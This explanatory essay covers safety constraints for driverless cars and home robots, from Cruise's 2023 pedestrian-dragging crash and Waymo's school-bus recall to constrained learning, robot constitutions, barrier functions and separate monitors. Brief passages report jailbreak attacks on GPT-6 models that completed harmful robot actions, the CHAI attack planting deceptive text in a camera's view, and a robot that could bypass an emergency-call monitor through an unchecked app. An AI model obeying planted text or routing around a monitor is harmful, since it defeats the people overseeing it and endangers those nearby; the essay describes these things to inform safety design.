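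On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody in it, which hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, the Cruise car started moving again to pull over and dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Pulling over after a crash is usually right, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another collision or block an ambulance. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company designed its software to minimise "safety risks and other disruption" after a collision. The software chose whether to pull over or stay still based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

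In an analysis included in the Cruise filing, Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced the wrong choice to an error about where the woman was. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision software relied on detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. It therefore started a pull-over instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the software rejected that position because of a mislabelled lane edge in the map, and drove on.

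After a collision, the software cautiously responded to anything other than a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian, so its failure to keep recognising the woman as a person didn't affect the response. But it wasn't similarly cautious about where she was. It had lost track of somebody a moment before hitting something, and didn't treat this as a reason to think she might be under the car.

An ordinary ODD probably would not have kept the car off that street. The car was in the city where Cruise ran its service, travelling below a 25 mph limit, and Koopman notes that the investigators mention no contributing environmental factors. The fallback relied on a set of assumptions, K′, that included "nobody is under the car", and that assumption was false. The car then stopped dragging the woman because of a check intended for mechanical faults. Her body was holding back one wheel, and the mismatch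 in wheel speeds put the car into a degraded state that made it stop. Otherwise, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

There was also an earlier warning. About 4.8 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either of them would get in the car's own way. An ODD could include "no collision under way nearby" as a condition, and the car could respond first by slowing down when that condition fails.

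Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. If such collisions occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in five million miles is between about 5 and 39 per cent, so this one was unlikely but not very surprising. A fleet that drove 100 million miles a year would have between one and ten a year on average, so an assumption that almost never fails for one car can fail regularly across a large fleet.

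The new software would have kept the car still. Koopman wants a more general rule that after such a collision, no car should move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone underneath. He thinks a short wait for remote staff would be worth the disruption, and suggests that public criticism of robotaxis blocking streets may have pushed designers away from waiting. The timing supports him, since remote assistants connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

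Still, relying on remote staff adds another assumption, and that night's events cast some doubt on it. Cruise's incident team first classed the crash as minor, based on what remote assistance had told it.

Most of the evidence comes from Cruise, including the data that Exponent relied on, and the published version of Exponent's analysis has large gaps. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm behind the wider investigation had both Cruise and General Motors as clients. The reported sequence of events is probably right, since it rests on video and sensor recordings and is unflattering to Cruise. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver couldn't have avoided hitting the woman, but it also calculated that a car that braked as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, would have missed her.

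### Adding values to the boundary

Clearing the road quickly can conflict with checking that nobody is under the car, and Cruise's fallback favoured one over the other without anyone having to state that choice. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes making such choices explicit in a *value-aligned operational design domain*, or VODD. A VODD ranks the goals that a vehicle may trade against each other, though the ranking can be incomplete. It also sets conditions for entering the domain, staying in it and leaving it, each with a required level of confidence. The conditions for leaving specify who takes over, such as the driver or a remote operator.

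In one example, a car on a motorway may choose for itself among three goals of equal rank: cutting emissions, saving time and helping traffic to flow. The car may start operating this way if it doesn't plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds, and may continue while traffic is normal and no exit is planned within 30 seconds. The driver has agreed to a journey up to 20 per cent longer than expected. If the car is 85 per cent confident that it will exceed this limit, it asks her what to do. If it is 70 per cent confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

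The limits for entering and staying probably differ so that the car doesn't take control and give it straight back. Thirty seconds also gives the driver little time to look up and understand the situation, and at 70 mph the car covers a bit over half a mile in that time. Rakow and colleagues therefore want the car to explain the conflict to her, estimate the last moment when her answer would still help, and prepare a manoeuvre in case she doesn't answer.

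The confidence levels contain value judgements, as do the thresholds that soften a strict ranking. By the formula used for the funeral, asking the driver at 85 per cent makes sense if a needless question is about 5.7 times as bad as running late without asking, and some drivers might agree that it is. Handing over at 70 per cent makes sense if a needless handover is 2.3 times as bad as missing a necessary one, but missing a necessary one seems worse. The numbers are only illustrations, and waiting at 60 per cent isn't the same as missing the handover, because the car keeps updating its estimate.

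A limit on where and when a system may operate can put a value into practice quite well if people can express that value as a place, a time or something that a sensor reliably detects. For example, keeping delivery robots away from a school at home time puts children's safety above prompt deliveries, and the robot doesn't need to recognise a child. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes existing operational design domains as functional boundaries, not ethical or social ones, but that distinction seems too neat.

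It helps less with the trade-offs that a VODD leaves to the vehicle. A car with three goals of equal rank has no basis for choosing between them, as with unranked rules in a rulebook. Rakow and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how often a vehicle may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned. They suggest approximations, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. A car could meet that target by driving gently on empty roads and still waste fuel in the city, where more people breathe the fumes. Their proposal is still a concept with a worked example, and they don't report a trial.

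A handover deliberately postpones a decision. This is reasonable if the person taking over has enough time and information to make the decision, and the right to make it. The driver can decide how late she is willing to be, but she has a much weaker claim to decide how closely the car may pass a cyclist, who has no part in the handover.

A handover also depends on the vehicle detecting the conflict. Rakow and colleagues describe a car that makes cyclists uncomfortable by overtaking too closely but cannot sense their discomfort, so it would never reach an exit condition based on that conflict. They suggest better sensors, a lower priority for journey time, or a ban on close overtaking. The ban looks the most dependable, because the car can obey it without sensing cyclists' discomfort.

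The same reasoning suggests a better boundary for the moments after a crash. The car could be allowed to move only if it has located everyone it was recently tracking nearby, rather than whenever it detects no one underneath. Cruise's car first detected the woman 38 seconds before it hit her and then lost track of her, so under this rule it would have stayed where it was. The rule would also delay a car when a passer-by had only walked behind a van, but that delay is acceptable after a collision.

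## Building constraints into a machine that learns

A rule such as "don't move until you have located everyone nearby" has no effect unless some part of the machine enforces it. Enforcing it is fairly easy if engineers wrote the machine's behaviour line by line. But many newer robots run on a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produces movements. Developers can't write a rule about bystanders directly into such a network, but they can shape what it learns, restrict the plans it follows, correct its movements as it makes them, or place a separate program between it and the outside world.

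### Training under a cost limit

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot earns a reward for success, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that it earns more. To add a constraint, developers also define a cost that counts violations, and then look for the behaviour that will

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ *d*

E is the expected value (the average over many runs), and *d* is the cost per run that the developers will tolerate. The 2026 survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* calls *d* a budget.

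Training algorithms often handle the limit by turning it into a price. They maximise

reward − λ(cost − *d*)

where λ is the price of a violation and can't be negative. If the average cost is above *d*, the algorithm raises λ, and if it is below, the algorithm lowers λ. With an ordinary fixed penalty, somebody guesses the price and finds out afterwards how much harm the robot does at that price. Here somebody chooses the amount of harm, and the algorithm searches for the price.

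Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this method to simulated household robots that had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. They used 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes and made sure that training covered situations that tend to go wrong, including narrow corners, obstacles the robot had seen but could no longer see, fragile things crowded around the target, objects balanced on an edge, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. They assigned a cost of 1 to each step that broke a rule, or to the last step if a violation unfolded over several.

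The table compares their method with training for success alone and with a fixed penalty for violations. The costs are averages per run.

| Task | Success only | Fixed penalty | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82% success, cost 12.4 | 75%, cost 4.8 | 87%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91%, cost 7.1 | 92%, cost 7.5 | 93%, cost 0.4 |
| Find it, then pick it up | 61%, cost 43.4 | 45%, cost 18.2 | 64%, cost 8.1 |

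Across the three tasks, the cost limit reduced violations by 84 per cent compared with training for success alone, and the robot completed slightly more tasks. The difference was largest when the tasks were practically impossible. The robot trained only for success kept colliding with things, at an average cost of 71.7, while the constrained robot tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop, at a cost of 2.2.

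The difficult scenes mattered as much as the algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in simplified one-room scenes without the added hazards, its score for safety violations on the finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and its success rate fell from 87 to 65 per cent. Training can only reduce the kinds of violation that occur during it, so it would probably give no protection against a hazard that nobody thought to simulate, such as an oxygen tube lying across the floor.

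Calinescu and colleagues similarly propose that ALMI's training data label situations as compliant or non-compliant, for example falls with and without the user's assent, so that the robot can learn the distinction. This should help, but the robot would only tend to follow the rule and could still break it.

### What a limit on the average allows

A limit on average cost doesn't limit the cost of any single run or action. Suppose *d* is 0.02 collisions per run. A robot that has one collision in each of two runs out of 100 meets the limit exactly, and so does a robot that has none in 999 runs and 20 in the thousandth.

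Something can still be said about individual runs. If costs are never negative, the proportion of runs that cost *a* or more can't exceed *d*/*a*. Zhang and colleagues set *d* at a fifth of the cost at which the success-only robot had settled, which for the finding task was about 2.3 violations per run. Up to 23 per cent of runs could then cost 10 or more without breaking the limit. Zhang and colleagues report that their method eliminated runs costing more than 10, which is better than the limit requires. (That is hard to square with the find-and-pick-up task, where the average alone was 8.1, so the claim probably describes an easier task.)

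Basing *d* on a baseline is common practice, and Zhang and colleagues defend it as a way to avoid an arbitrary number. But it makes the safety limit depend on how badly another robot behaved. A less safe baseline would have produced a looser limit, and neither limit reflects what someone living with the robot would tolerate. The cost also ignores differences in severity. Knocking a knife off a table adds 1 to the cost, while scraping along a wall for ten steps adds 10.

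The researchers' formula also gives later costs less weight, because it multiplies the weight by a discount factor at each step. If the factor were 0.99, a collision at step 300 would count for about a twentieth as much as one at the start, even though it would do the same damage to the woman's vase.

The obvious remedy is to set *d* to zero, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if practically every run costs zero. *FISAR* (2020) explains that a rule about each individual action can be rewritten this way by counting violations without a discount. In practice, training doesn't reliably eliminate violations. In simulated tests reported in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two standard constrained-learning methods still committed violations with a limit of zero, because they learn what to avoid by making mistakes. For the same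 reason, the guarantee doesn't cover the training itself. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) notes that this kind of algorithm ensures safety only once it has converged on a solution, which is a good reason to train in a simulator.

The limit also holds only for conditions like those in training. Zhang and colleagues tested the finding task after changing the colours, lighting and materials separately and then all together. The average costs were 3.1, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.2, all above the limit of about 2.3 that the robot had met in training. The constrained robot was still far safer than the unconstrained one, and the researchers reasonably count this as robust.

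The evidence from real robots is limited. Zhang and colleagues ran one pick-up task on a two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation. After a simulated robot drops a glass, the next run starts with a clean floor. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, points out that resetting a simulation doesn't show that a robot could recover physically.

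More recently, researchers have tried to avoid relying on averages. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains the robot to estimate whether it can still avoid an unsafe state. While it can, it pursues the task, and when it gets close to an unsafe state, it concentrates on recovering. Across five benchmarks, this reduced safety cost by 57 per cent on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. This still isn't proof that the robot will stay safe, because the boundary between the two modes is learned from safety scores that another AI model assigned to images.

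*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) retests SafeVLA's robots using a better measure for deciding whether to let one into a home. It counts a run as a safe success only if the robot completes the task with no violations. The rate of safe success can be much lower than the overall success rate. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that, on the SafeVLA-Bench benchmark, robots with success rates above 90 per cent on tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18 to 28 per cent of episodes. On a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 per cent of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

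### Rules for a planner

SafeVLA-Bench states its rules in *temporal logic*, a notation for conditions that unfold over time. Its basic operators include G ("always"), F ("at some point") and U ("until"). ALMI's rule about smoke alarms, for example, becomes

G(alarm → F[0,2] call)

which means that whenever the alarm goes off, a call must follow within two minutes. A rule for the robot's pasta recipe might be

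(¬add pasta) U boiling

which means that nobody adds the pasta until the water boils. SafeVLA-Bench uses such rules to mark a run after it has ended. A planner can also use them beforehand, by rejecting every plan that would break one.

Checking a whole plan can prevent problems that a step-by-step check would detect too late. Suppose a robot must never leave the kitchen while the stove is on, and the sauce is in a hall cupboard. A planner that accounts for the rule will fetch the sauce first. A robot that checks only its next move might light the stove, put the water on, and then be unable to leave the kitchen to get the sauce.

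The planner guarantees that every plan it approves obeys the rules, as long as its list of facts is correct and each action has the effect its model predicts. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both the strength of this guarantee and its dependence on those conditions. In its system, ValuePlanner, a language model weighs competing values and proposes a goal, such as a cup filled with water. A conventional planning program then looks for a sequence of actions to achieve it. If the program finds none, the researchers treat this as proof that the goal is unreachable from the current state, which catches many of the language model's mistakes.

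But "the current state" is a complete list of facts that the simulator supplies, such as which objects are on the table and whether the fridge is open. A robot in a real kitchen would have to work these out from its camera. The researchers also merged caring for others and following rules into a single value, because their simulated home contains no other people. The architecture may well be useful for a care robot, but the experiment couldn't show how the robot would treat other people who enter the home, such as a plumber.

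### Robot constitutions

Language models let designers write the rules in plain English in the planner's prompt instead of in formal notation. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call these rules a *robot constitution*. The model takes the constitution, an image, a description of the situation and an instruction, and outputs whether the instruction breaks a rule. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model flags this as breaking a rule about fire hazards and suggests turning off the stove.

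The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, generated many of the rules from examples. They started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices and had an image model add a hazard, such as a small child next to the robot. A language model then wrote desirable and undesirable instructions for the new scene, and rules to exclude the undesirable ones. Other examples came from hospital reports of injuries. The resulting benchmark, ASIMOV, tests whether a model's judgements about what is undesirable match people's.

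With the best constitution, the model agreed with people 84.3 per cent of the time, more than with human-written constitutions or with none. An automatic process for amending rules raised agreement under one generated constitution from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. Even the best score leaves disagreement on nearly one question in six. Some of those disagreements may be harmless, since Sermanet and colleagues accept that people themselves differ about what is desirable. The score also measures how the model answers questions, not how it behaves. The household models that Han and colleagues tested often recognised which value an action served but still failed to follow an instruction to put that value first.

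The main advantage of a constitution is that the people affected can read it. The woman's daughter can object to a sentence about when the robot may enter the bathroom, but she can't check a temporal-logic formula. Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend one constitution for every robot, because laws and customs differ. They also found that short, general constitutions rely more on the underlying model being well aligned, while long, prescriptive ones hold up better if someone has tampered with the model.

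A constitution is also only text in a prompt, and an attacker can add more text. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports attacks by Sun and Zhang (2026) on OpenAI's GPT-6 models running in the company's coding agent, Codex. Human judges rated 72 to 94 per cent of the attacks successful, and the models never refused. On a physical robot arm, GPT-6 Astra completed the harmful action in all five tasks, though the researchers tried each task only once.

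Google DeepMind has since released a harder version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, introduced in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). It has three parts. In the first, the model answers questions about the risk and severity of injuries. In the second, it is given the limits of a particular body, such as 10 kg per arm, and must point to the objects it may lift. In the third, it watches a video of an accident and must identify the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury. Models tended to score lower on images, video and actions than on text, which is worrying because a robot detects danger mostly through its camera. According to the summary in *ARC* (2026), no model reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific body. The smaller models that can run on the robot itself scored lower than large ones in the cloud, so a robot that loses its internet connection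 may judge danger less well.

The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out on 30 July 2026 with the Gemini Robotics 2 models. It tests a planner that gives instructions to a separate action model. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, the benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These abilities are closer to what a home robot needs than those tested by the questions in the first version. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that in Google's own tests the new planner stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear.

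A robot whose job is to hand someone a plate should not stop whenever a person is near. *LEASH* (2026) tested several models on simulated and physical robots and found that some worked smoothly in simulation but became too cautious around people in similar scenes on the physical robots.

A good benchmark score doesn't mean that a model is ready for a care home. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, including healthcare and transportation. *ARC* describes ASIMOV-Agentic as necessary but insufficient, because it doesn't settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

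### Keeping half a metre away

Whatever the plan, a controller has to decide many times a second how fast the robot moves. A *barrier function* limits that decision directly. It is a quantity *h* that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. To keep a robot at least half a metre from people, let

*h* = distance to the nearest person − 0.5 m

The controller must then choose movements for which

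d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The left-hand side is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is a decay rate that the designer chooses. The inequality limits how fast the robot can use up its safety margin, in proportion to how much is left.

Suppose the person stands still and the robot approaches at speed *v*, so *h* shrinks at rate *v*. The condition becomes *v* ≤ α*h*. With α at 1 per second, a robot 1.5 metres away has *h* = 1 and may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 0.7 metres it may approach at up to 0.2 metres per second, and at half a metre it may not approach at all. If the robot always moves at the highest permitted speed, *h* after *t* seconds is its starting value multiplied by e^(−α*t*). Starting from 1.5 metres, the robot would be 0.87 metres away after one second and 0.55 after three, and would never reach half a metre.

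The learned model can still propose the movements. A filter checks each proposal against the inequality and, if the proposal breaks it, substitutes the closest movement that satisfies it. *VLSA* (2025) describes adding a layer of explicit constraints to an existing VLA without retraining it. It criticises methods like SafeVLA's because their safety depends on what the model produces.

The barrier applies at every moment, unlike a limit on average cost. A robot that starts in the safe region stays there as long as it can always find a permitted movement, a property engineers call forward invariance. In the simulated tests where constrained learning failed to reach zero violations, a related method that checks each action and guarantees this property had no violations in any experiment, but earned slightly less reward.

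The guarantee holds only if the robot can find a permitted movement. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.2 metres per second, the margin shrinks even when the robot stands still, and the condition becomes *v* ≤ α*h* − 1.2. At 1.5 metres, *v* can be at most −0.2, so the robot has to back away at 0.2 metres per second. At half a metre, it has to retreat as fast as the person advances, which it can't do if there is a wall behind it. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (2021) found many such states in its simulated tasks, where the robot hadn't yet done anything unsafe but no action would keep it safe. A hand-designed safety measure also failed in some of the environments, and training the measure together with the controller worked better.

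The brakes also have to be good enough. A robot that follows the limit exactly must slow down at a rate of α²*h*. With α at 1, a robot 1.5 metres away has to brake at 1 metre per second squared, which is gentle. With α at 3, it could be moving at 3 metres per second at the same distance, but would have to brake at 9 metres per second squared, which would be very hard for a heavy machine on a kitchen floor. A robot with a high α therefore approaches fast and brakes late, and the woman might find it terrifying even if it were mathematically guaranteed to stop.

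The designer also has to choose the minimum distance the robot keeps from people. Half a metre would suit a robot passing a visitor in the hall, but a robot that never comes closer can't steady someone who is about to fall. The designer could make an exception for when a person asks for help, but the controller would then need to detect the request, which a distance sensor can't do.

### A separate monitor

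Rules about requests and refusals fit better into a guardrail that runs separately from the main controller. Calinescu and colleagues propose one for R3′, ALMI's repaired rule about falls. If it follows their table of revised rules rather than their prose, which leaves out responsiveness, and gives the smoke alarm priority, the monitor would work like this:

1. The detector reports a person on the floor, and the monitor starts a clock.
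2. The robot asks "Are you okay?" and the monitor reads two measures, whether the person is responsive and whether she assents to a call.
3. If she is responsive and doesn't assent, the monitor blocks emergency calls until one minute after the detection.
4. In every other case, including silence, it lets calls through and checks that one goes out within four minutes.
5. If the smoke alarm has gone off, it lets the call through whatever she said.

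If she takes 20 seconds to answer the robot's question, the block lasts only another 40. The rule also doesn't specify how long the robot should wait for her reply. If the monitor treated the first second of silence as unresponsiveness, the robot could call an ambulance before she had a chance to refuse it. Waiting half a minute would leave three and a half minutes for the call, which seems a fair compromise.

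Step 4 also requires a monitor that can start actions as well as block them. A monitor that can only block can enforce a ban but not a duty. If the main controller never tries to call, the monitor has nothing to block, and the woman stays on the floor. To enforce all of R3′, the monitor needs its own access to the phone so it can place the call itself, say after three and a half minutes.

A guardrail is useful because its guarantee doesn't depend on what the main controller has learned. Even if the controller is a network with billions of parameters that nobody understands, the monitor may be a page of code that an engineer can check completely. Developers can also replace the network and keep the monitor, or change the monitor without retraining the network. The guarantee holds only if every command passes through the monitor. If the robot can also place calls through its calendar app, and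 the monitor doesn't check that app's commands, the robot can bypass the block on emergency calls.

Even a correctly designed monitor that supervises movement may guarantee safety only with some probability. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) pairs an unverified AI controller with a "safety advisor." The physical system is partly random, and in one version of the problem the advisor must make a safety violation as unlikely as possible.

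### When the symbols are wrong

All of these methods rely on words like "person", "stove on" and "assents" being true when the machine records them as true. Researchers call the link between such a symbol and the thing it stands for *grounding*. The table gives an example of what can go wrong with each method.

| Constraint | What the machine must get right | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit in training | Which objects are fragile or dangerous | The robot doesn't recognise an unfamiliar heater and touches it |
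| Rule about leaving the kitchen | Whether the stove is on | The camera can't see a small flame in bright sunlight |
| Barrier at half a metre | Where the nearest person is | The sensor finds her body but misses her outstretched arm |
| Monitor for R3′ | Whether she responds and assents | The robot takes a voice on the television for hers |

The last error is especially bad. She is unconscious, but the robot mistakes the sound of the television for a response and records her as responsive but not assenting, so the monitor blocks the call. The repair to R3 was supposed to prevent this, but a wrong measure brings the original fault back even though the logic is correct.

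Suppose, for illustration, that the robot detects 95 per cent of falls and correctly recognises an unconscious person as unresponsive 97 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, it handles about 92 per cent of falls that leave someone unconscious correctly. Even a proof that the monitor follows R3′ wouldn't help in the other 8 per cent.

A second detector would help if it failed in different circumstances from the first. Two independent detectors that each miss 5 per cent of falls would together miss only one in 400. But two cameras in the same dark bedroom aren't independent, so a pressure mat by the bed would complement the camera better than another camera would. A monitor that gets its information from the controller it supervises isn't independent either, because any error in that information will affect both.

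Designers can also decide which way the machine should err. The monitor could treat the person as responsive only if the voice comes from where she is lying, and otherwise let the call go ahead. This would send more ambulances needlessly to people who mumble a refusal.

People can cause perception errors deliberately. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes CHAI, an attack that places deceptive text where a robot's camera will see it. A filter on the robot's written instructions might not catch this text, because it arrives through the camera.

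Zhang and colleagues' real robot shows that better perception can be part of the solution. They used a separate pretrained model to turn raw images into estimates of each object's position and orientation, and gave the robot those estimates instead of the images. This made the simulated and real inputs more alike, but it also made safety depend on those estimates. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes an earlier generation of the company's robot models, says that the feature that stops work when it detects someone entering the area is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

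### Checking a design against the rules

Engineers can find some faults that don't involve perception before they build anything. Calinescu and colleagues describe a way to check a design drawn in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software. The diagram shows the robot's states, the events that move it from one to another, and how long things take. A tool translates the diagram and the rules into tock-CSP, the mathematical notation that can also reveal conflicts between rules. Another program then searches for a sequence of events that the design allows but the rules forbid, and prints the sequence if it finds one.

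Their example is a design for ALMI in which the engineers have accidentally given priority to finishing the current task. Checked against the fall rule, the design produces this sequence, in which each "tock" marks a minute:

1. Mealtime arrives, the user isn't occupied, and the robot informs her.
2. *Tock.* The robot starts fetching ingredients.
3. The robot detects a person on the floor.
4. *Tock, tock, tock.* The robot gives up fetching ingredients.
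5. *Tock, tock.* The person assents, and the robot calls emergency support.

Five tocks separate the fall from the call. The delay is therefore more than four minutes, though perhaps only slightly, since the fall could have come just before the first tock. This breaks the original R3 and, because the person assents, R3′ as well. The robot spent three tocks on the pasta and then two more before it had an answer about the call. If it had abandoned the pasta at once, two tocks would have been well within the limit.

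An ordinary test might have missed this. The robot responds promptly when idle, so it would have passed a test in which someone lay down on the floor of a quiet laboratory. The checker finds the problem because it searches the combinations of events that the diagram allows, including a fall during a cooking task.

If the engineers correct the design and the checker finds no violation, they have a proof about the diagram. The proof applies to the robot only if the robot behaves as the diagram does. In the diagram, the robot stops fetching ingredients instantly, but a real robot might be carrying a pan of boiling water and have to find somewhere to put it down. Assent is either true or false in the diagram, whereas a real speech recogniser might need three attempts to hear a frightened person. Timing also starts only when the robot detects the woman, however long she has already been lying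 there.

Software can generate the robot's code from the RoboChart diagram, which avoids the mismatches a programmer could introduce by copying the design by hand. But the generated code still relies on detectors, motors and a phone connection that the diagram describes only in outline. For example, a learned fall detector may appear in the diagram as a single event.

A more detailed model would narrow the gap. Calinescu and colleagues suggest using digital twins, which are detailed simulations of the robot and its surroundings, but add that nobody has yet worked out how to link them formally to the rules. Rueß, who is more sceptical, objects to the term "digital twin" because it implies an exact match with the world that no model can provide. He also warns that machines may behave unexpectedly when they move from a virtual setting to a physical one. Both points seem right, since greater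 detail catches more faults, but somebody has to check each added detail, such as the time it takes to put down a pan, against the world.

The failures a checker finds are often more useful than its proofs, because engineers can test them on the real machine. With ALMI, they could send the robot for the pasta, have someone lie down on the kitchen floor, and time the call.

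## How a sound requirement stops being valid

If ALMI passes that test, its engineers know that one version of the robot, in one kitchen, follows a rule that people wanted when they wrote it. Once the robot is in service, an update can replace S, the surroundings can stop matching K, or people can stop wanting R. A proxy can also stop showing whether the robot is respecting the value, even though the robot still measures exactly what it measured before.

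| What changes | What fails | Example in the home |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | S | An update makes the fall detector ignore slow slides off a chair |
| The surroundings | K | A new bed hides part of the floor from the camera |
| What people require | R | The woman no longer wants her daughter to hear about every fall |
| The meaning of a proxy | The link between a measure and a value | She now says yes to whatever the robot asks |

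Strictly speaking, when a proxy loses its meaning, K has also failed, because K has to include an assumption such as "when the robot hears a yes, she has made a choice". But this assumption can become false while the software, the furniture and the woman's stated wishes all stay the same, so people are likely to look for the fault in the wrong place.

A specification that seems to have stopped being valid may have been invalid from the start, in conditions that nobody had tested. Engineers can partly check this by replaying recorded scenes. If the old software fails on the old scenes, the specification was never valid. If the old software handles them but the new software doesn't, the update caused the failure. If the old software handles the old scenes but fails on recent ones, the surroundings have probably changed.

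Replaying recorded scenes doesn't help with situations that nobody recorded, and a run of passed tests can be luck. A car that fails at one in 1,000 stopped school buses has a 61 per cent chance of passing its first 500 such tests.

### A software release and a stopped school bus

Waymo designed its driverless cars to stay out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 it issued a software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. It deployed the release widely in mid-September.

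Waymo described the failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). After the release, a car stopping or stopped for a school bus could calculate that it might be holding up the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive on to get out of the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The release changed the predictions that the feature relied on, but not the aim of keeping out of a bus's way. The feature depended on the domain assumption that the predictor can tell when a bus is waiting to move, which another team's improvement could make false. As Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, a bus with its stop arm out won't leave until the driver has closed the door and turned off the signals, so it isn't waiting for anyone to clear the road.

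The first event that Waymo later traced to this behaviour happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on before the stop arm had retracted. On the same date in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street beside a stopped bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, past the extended crossing arm and close to children getting off. It then turned left and drove along the other side of the bus, past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after seeing a media report.

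Waymo's engineers found the problem that month while analysing an increase in such events. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a hotfix without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The company told NHTSA that it knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and that no collisions had occurred.

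In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the Austin school district's lawyers counted 19 times that its cars had illegally passed school buses since the start of the school year. In one case, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it that software updates were in place. Those five show that the reassurance was premature, but not that the hotfix failed, because Waymo didn't finish installing it on every car until 17 November.

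The district demanded in a letter that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, and a district official told FOX 7 Austin that the company had disagreed with the district's risk assessment (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). Four days after the letter, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

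Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems, which all had the new software already, so no car had to go to a workshop. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and that it wouldn't suspend service.

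### After the fix

The cars kept passing buses. School officials showed Waymo a video from 1 December in which they said a bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute before a Waymo car went by. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses* (2025) quotes their view that the November changes had not resolved the problem. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that on 19 December a car drove through an opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross to a waiting bus.

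An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, at least in part. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. A bus had stopped in Austin with its lights flashing and both stop arms out, on an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

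A Waymo car asked a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

Correcting how the car treats priority vehicles can't prevent this. The car had stopped, and the question it sent suggests that its software had detected a possible school bus. The false assumption was that the person who answered would be right, much as the fall-detecting robot relies on somebody picking up the phone. NHTSA's letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), had required Waymo to explain how the system or a remote assistant decides that a car may go forward despite a stopped school bus.

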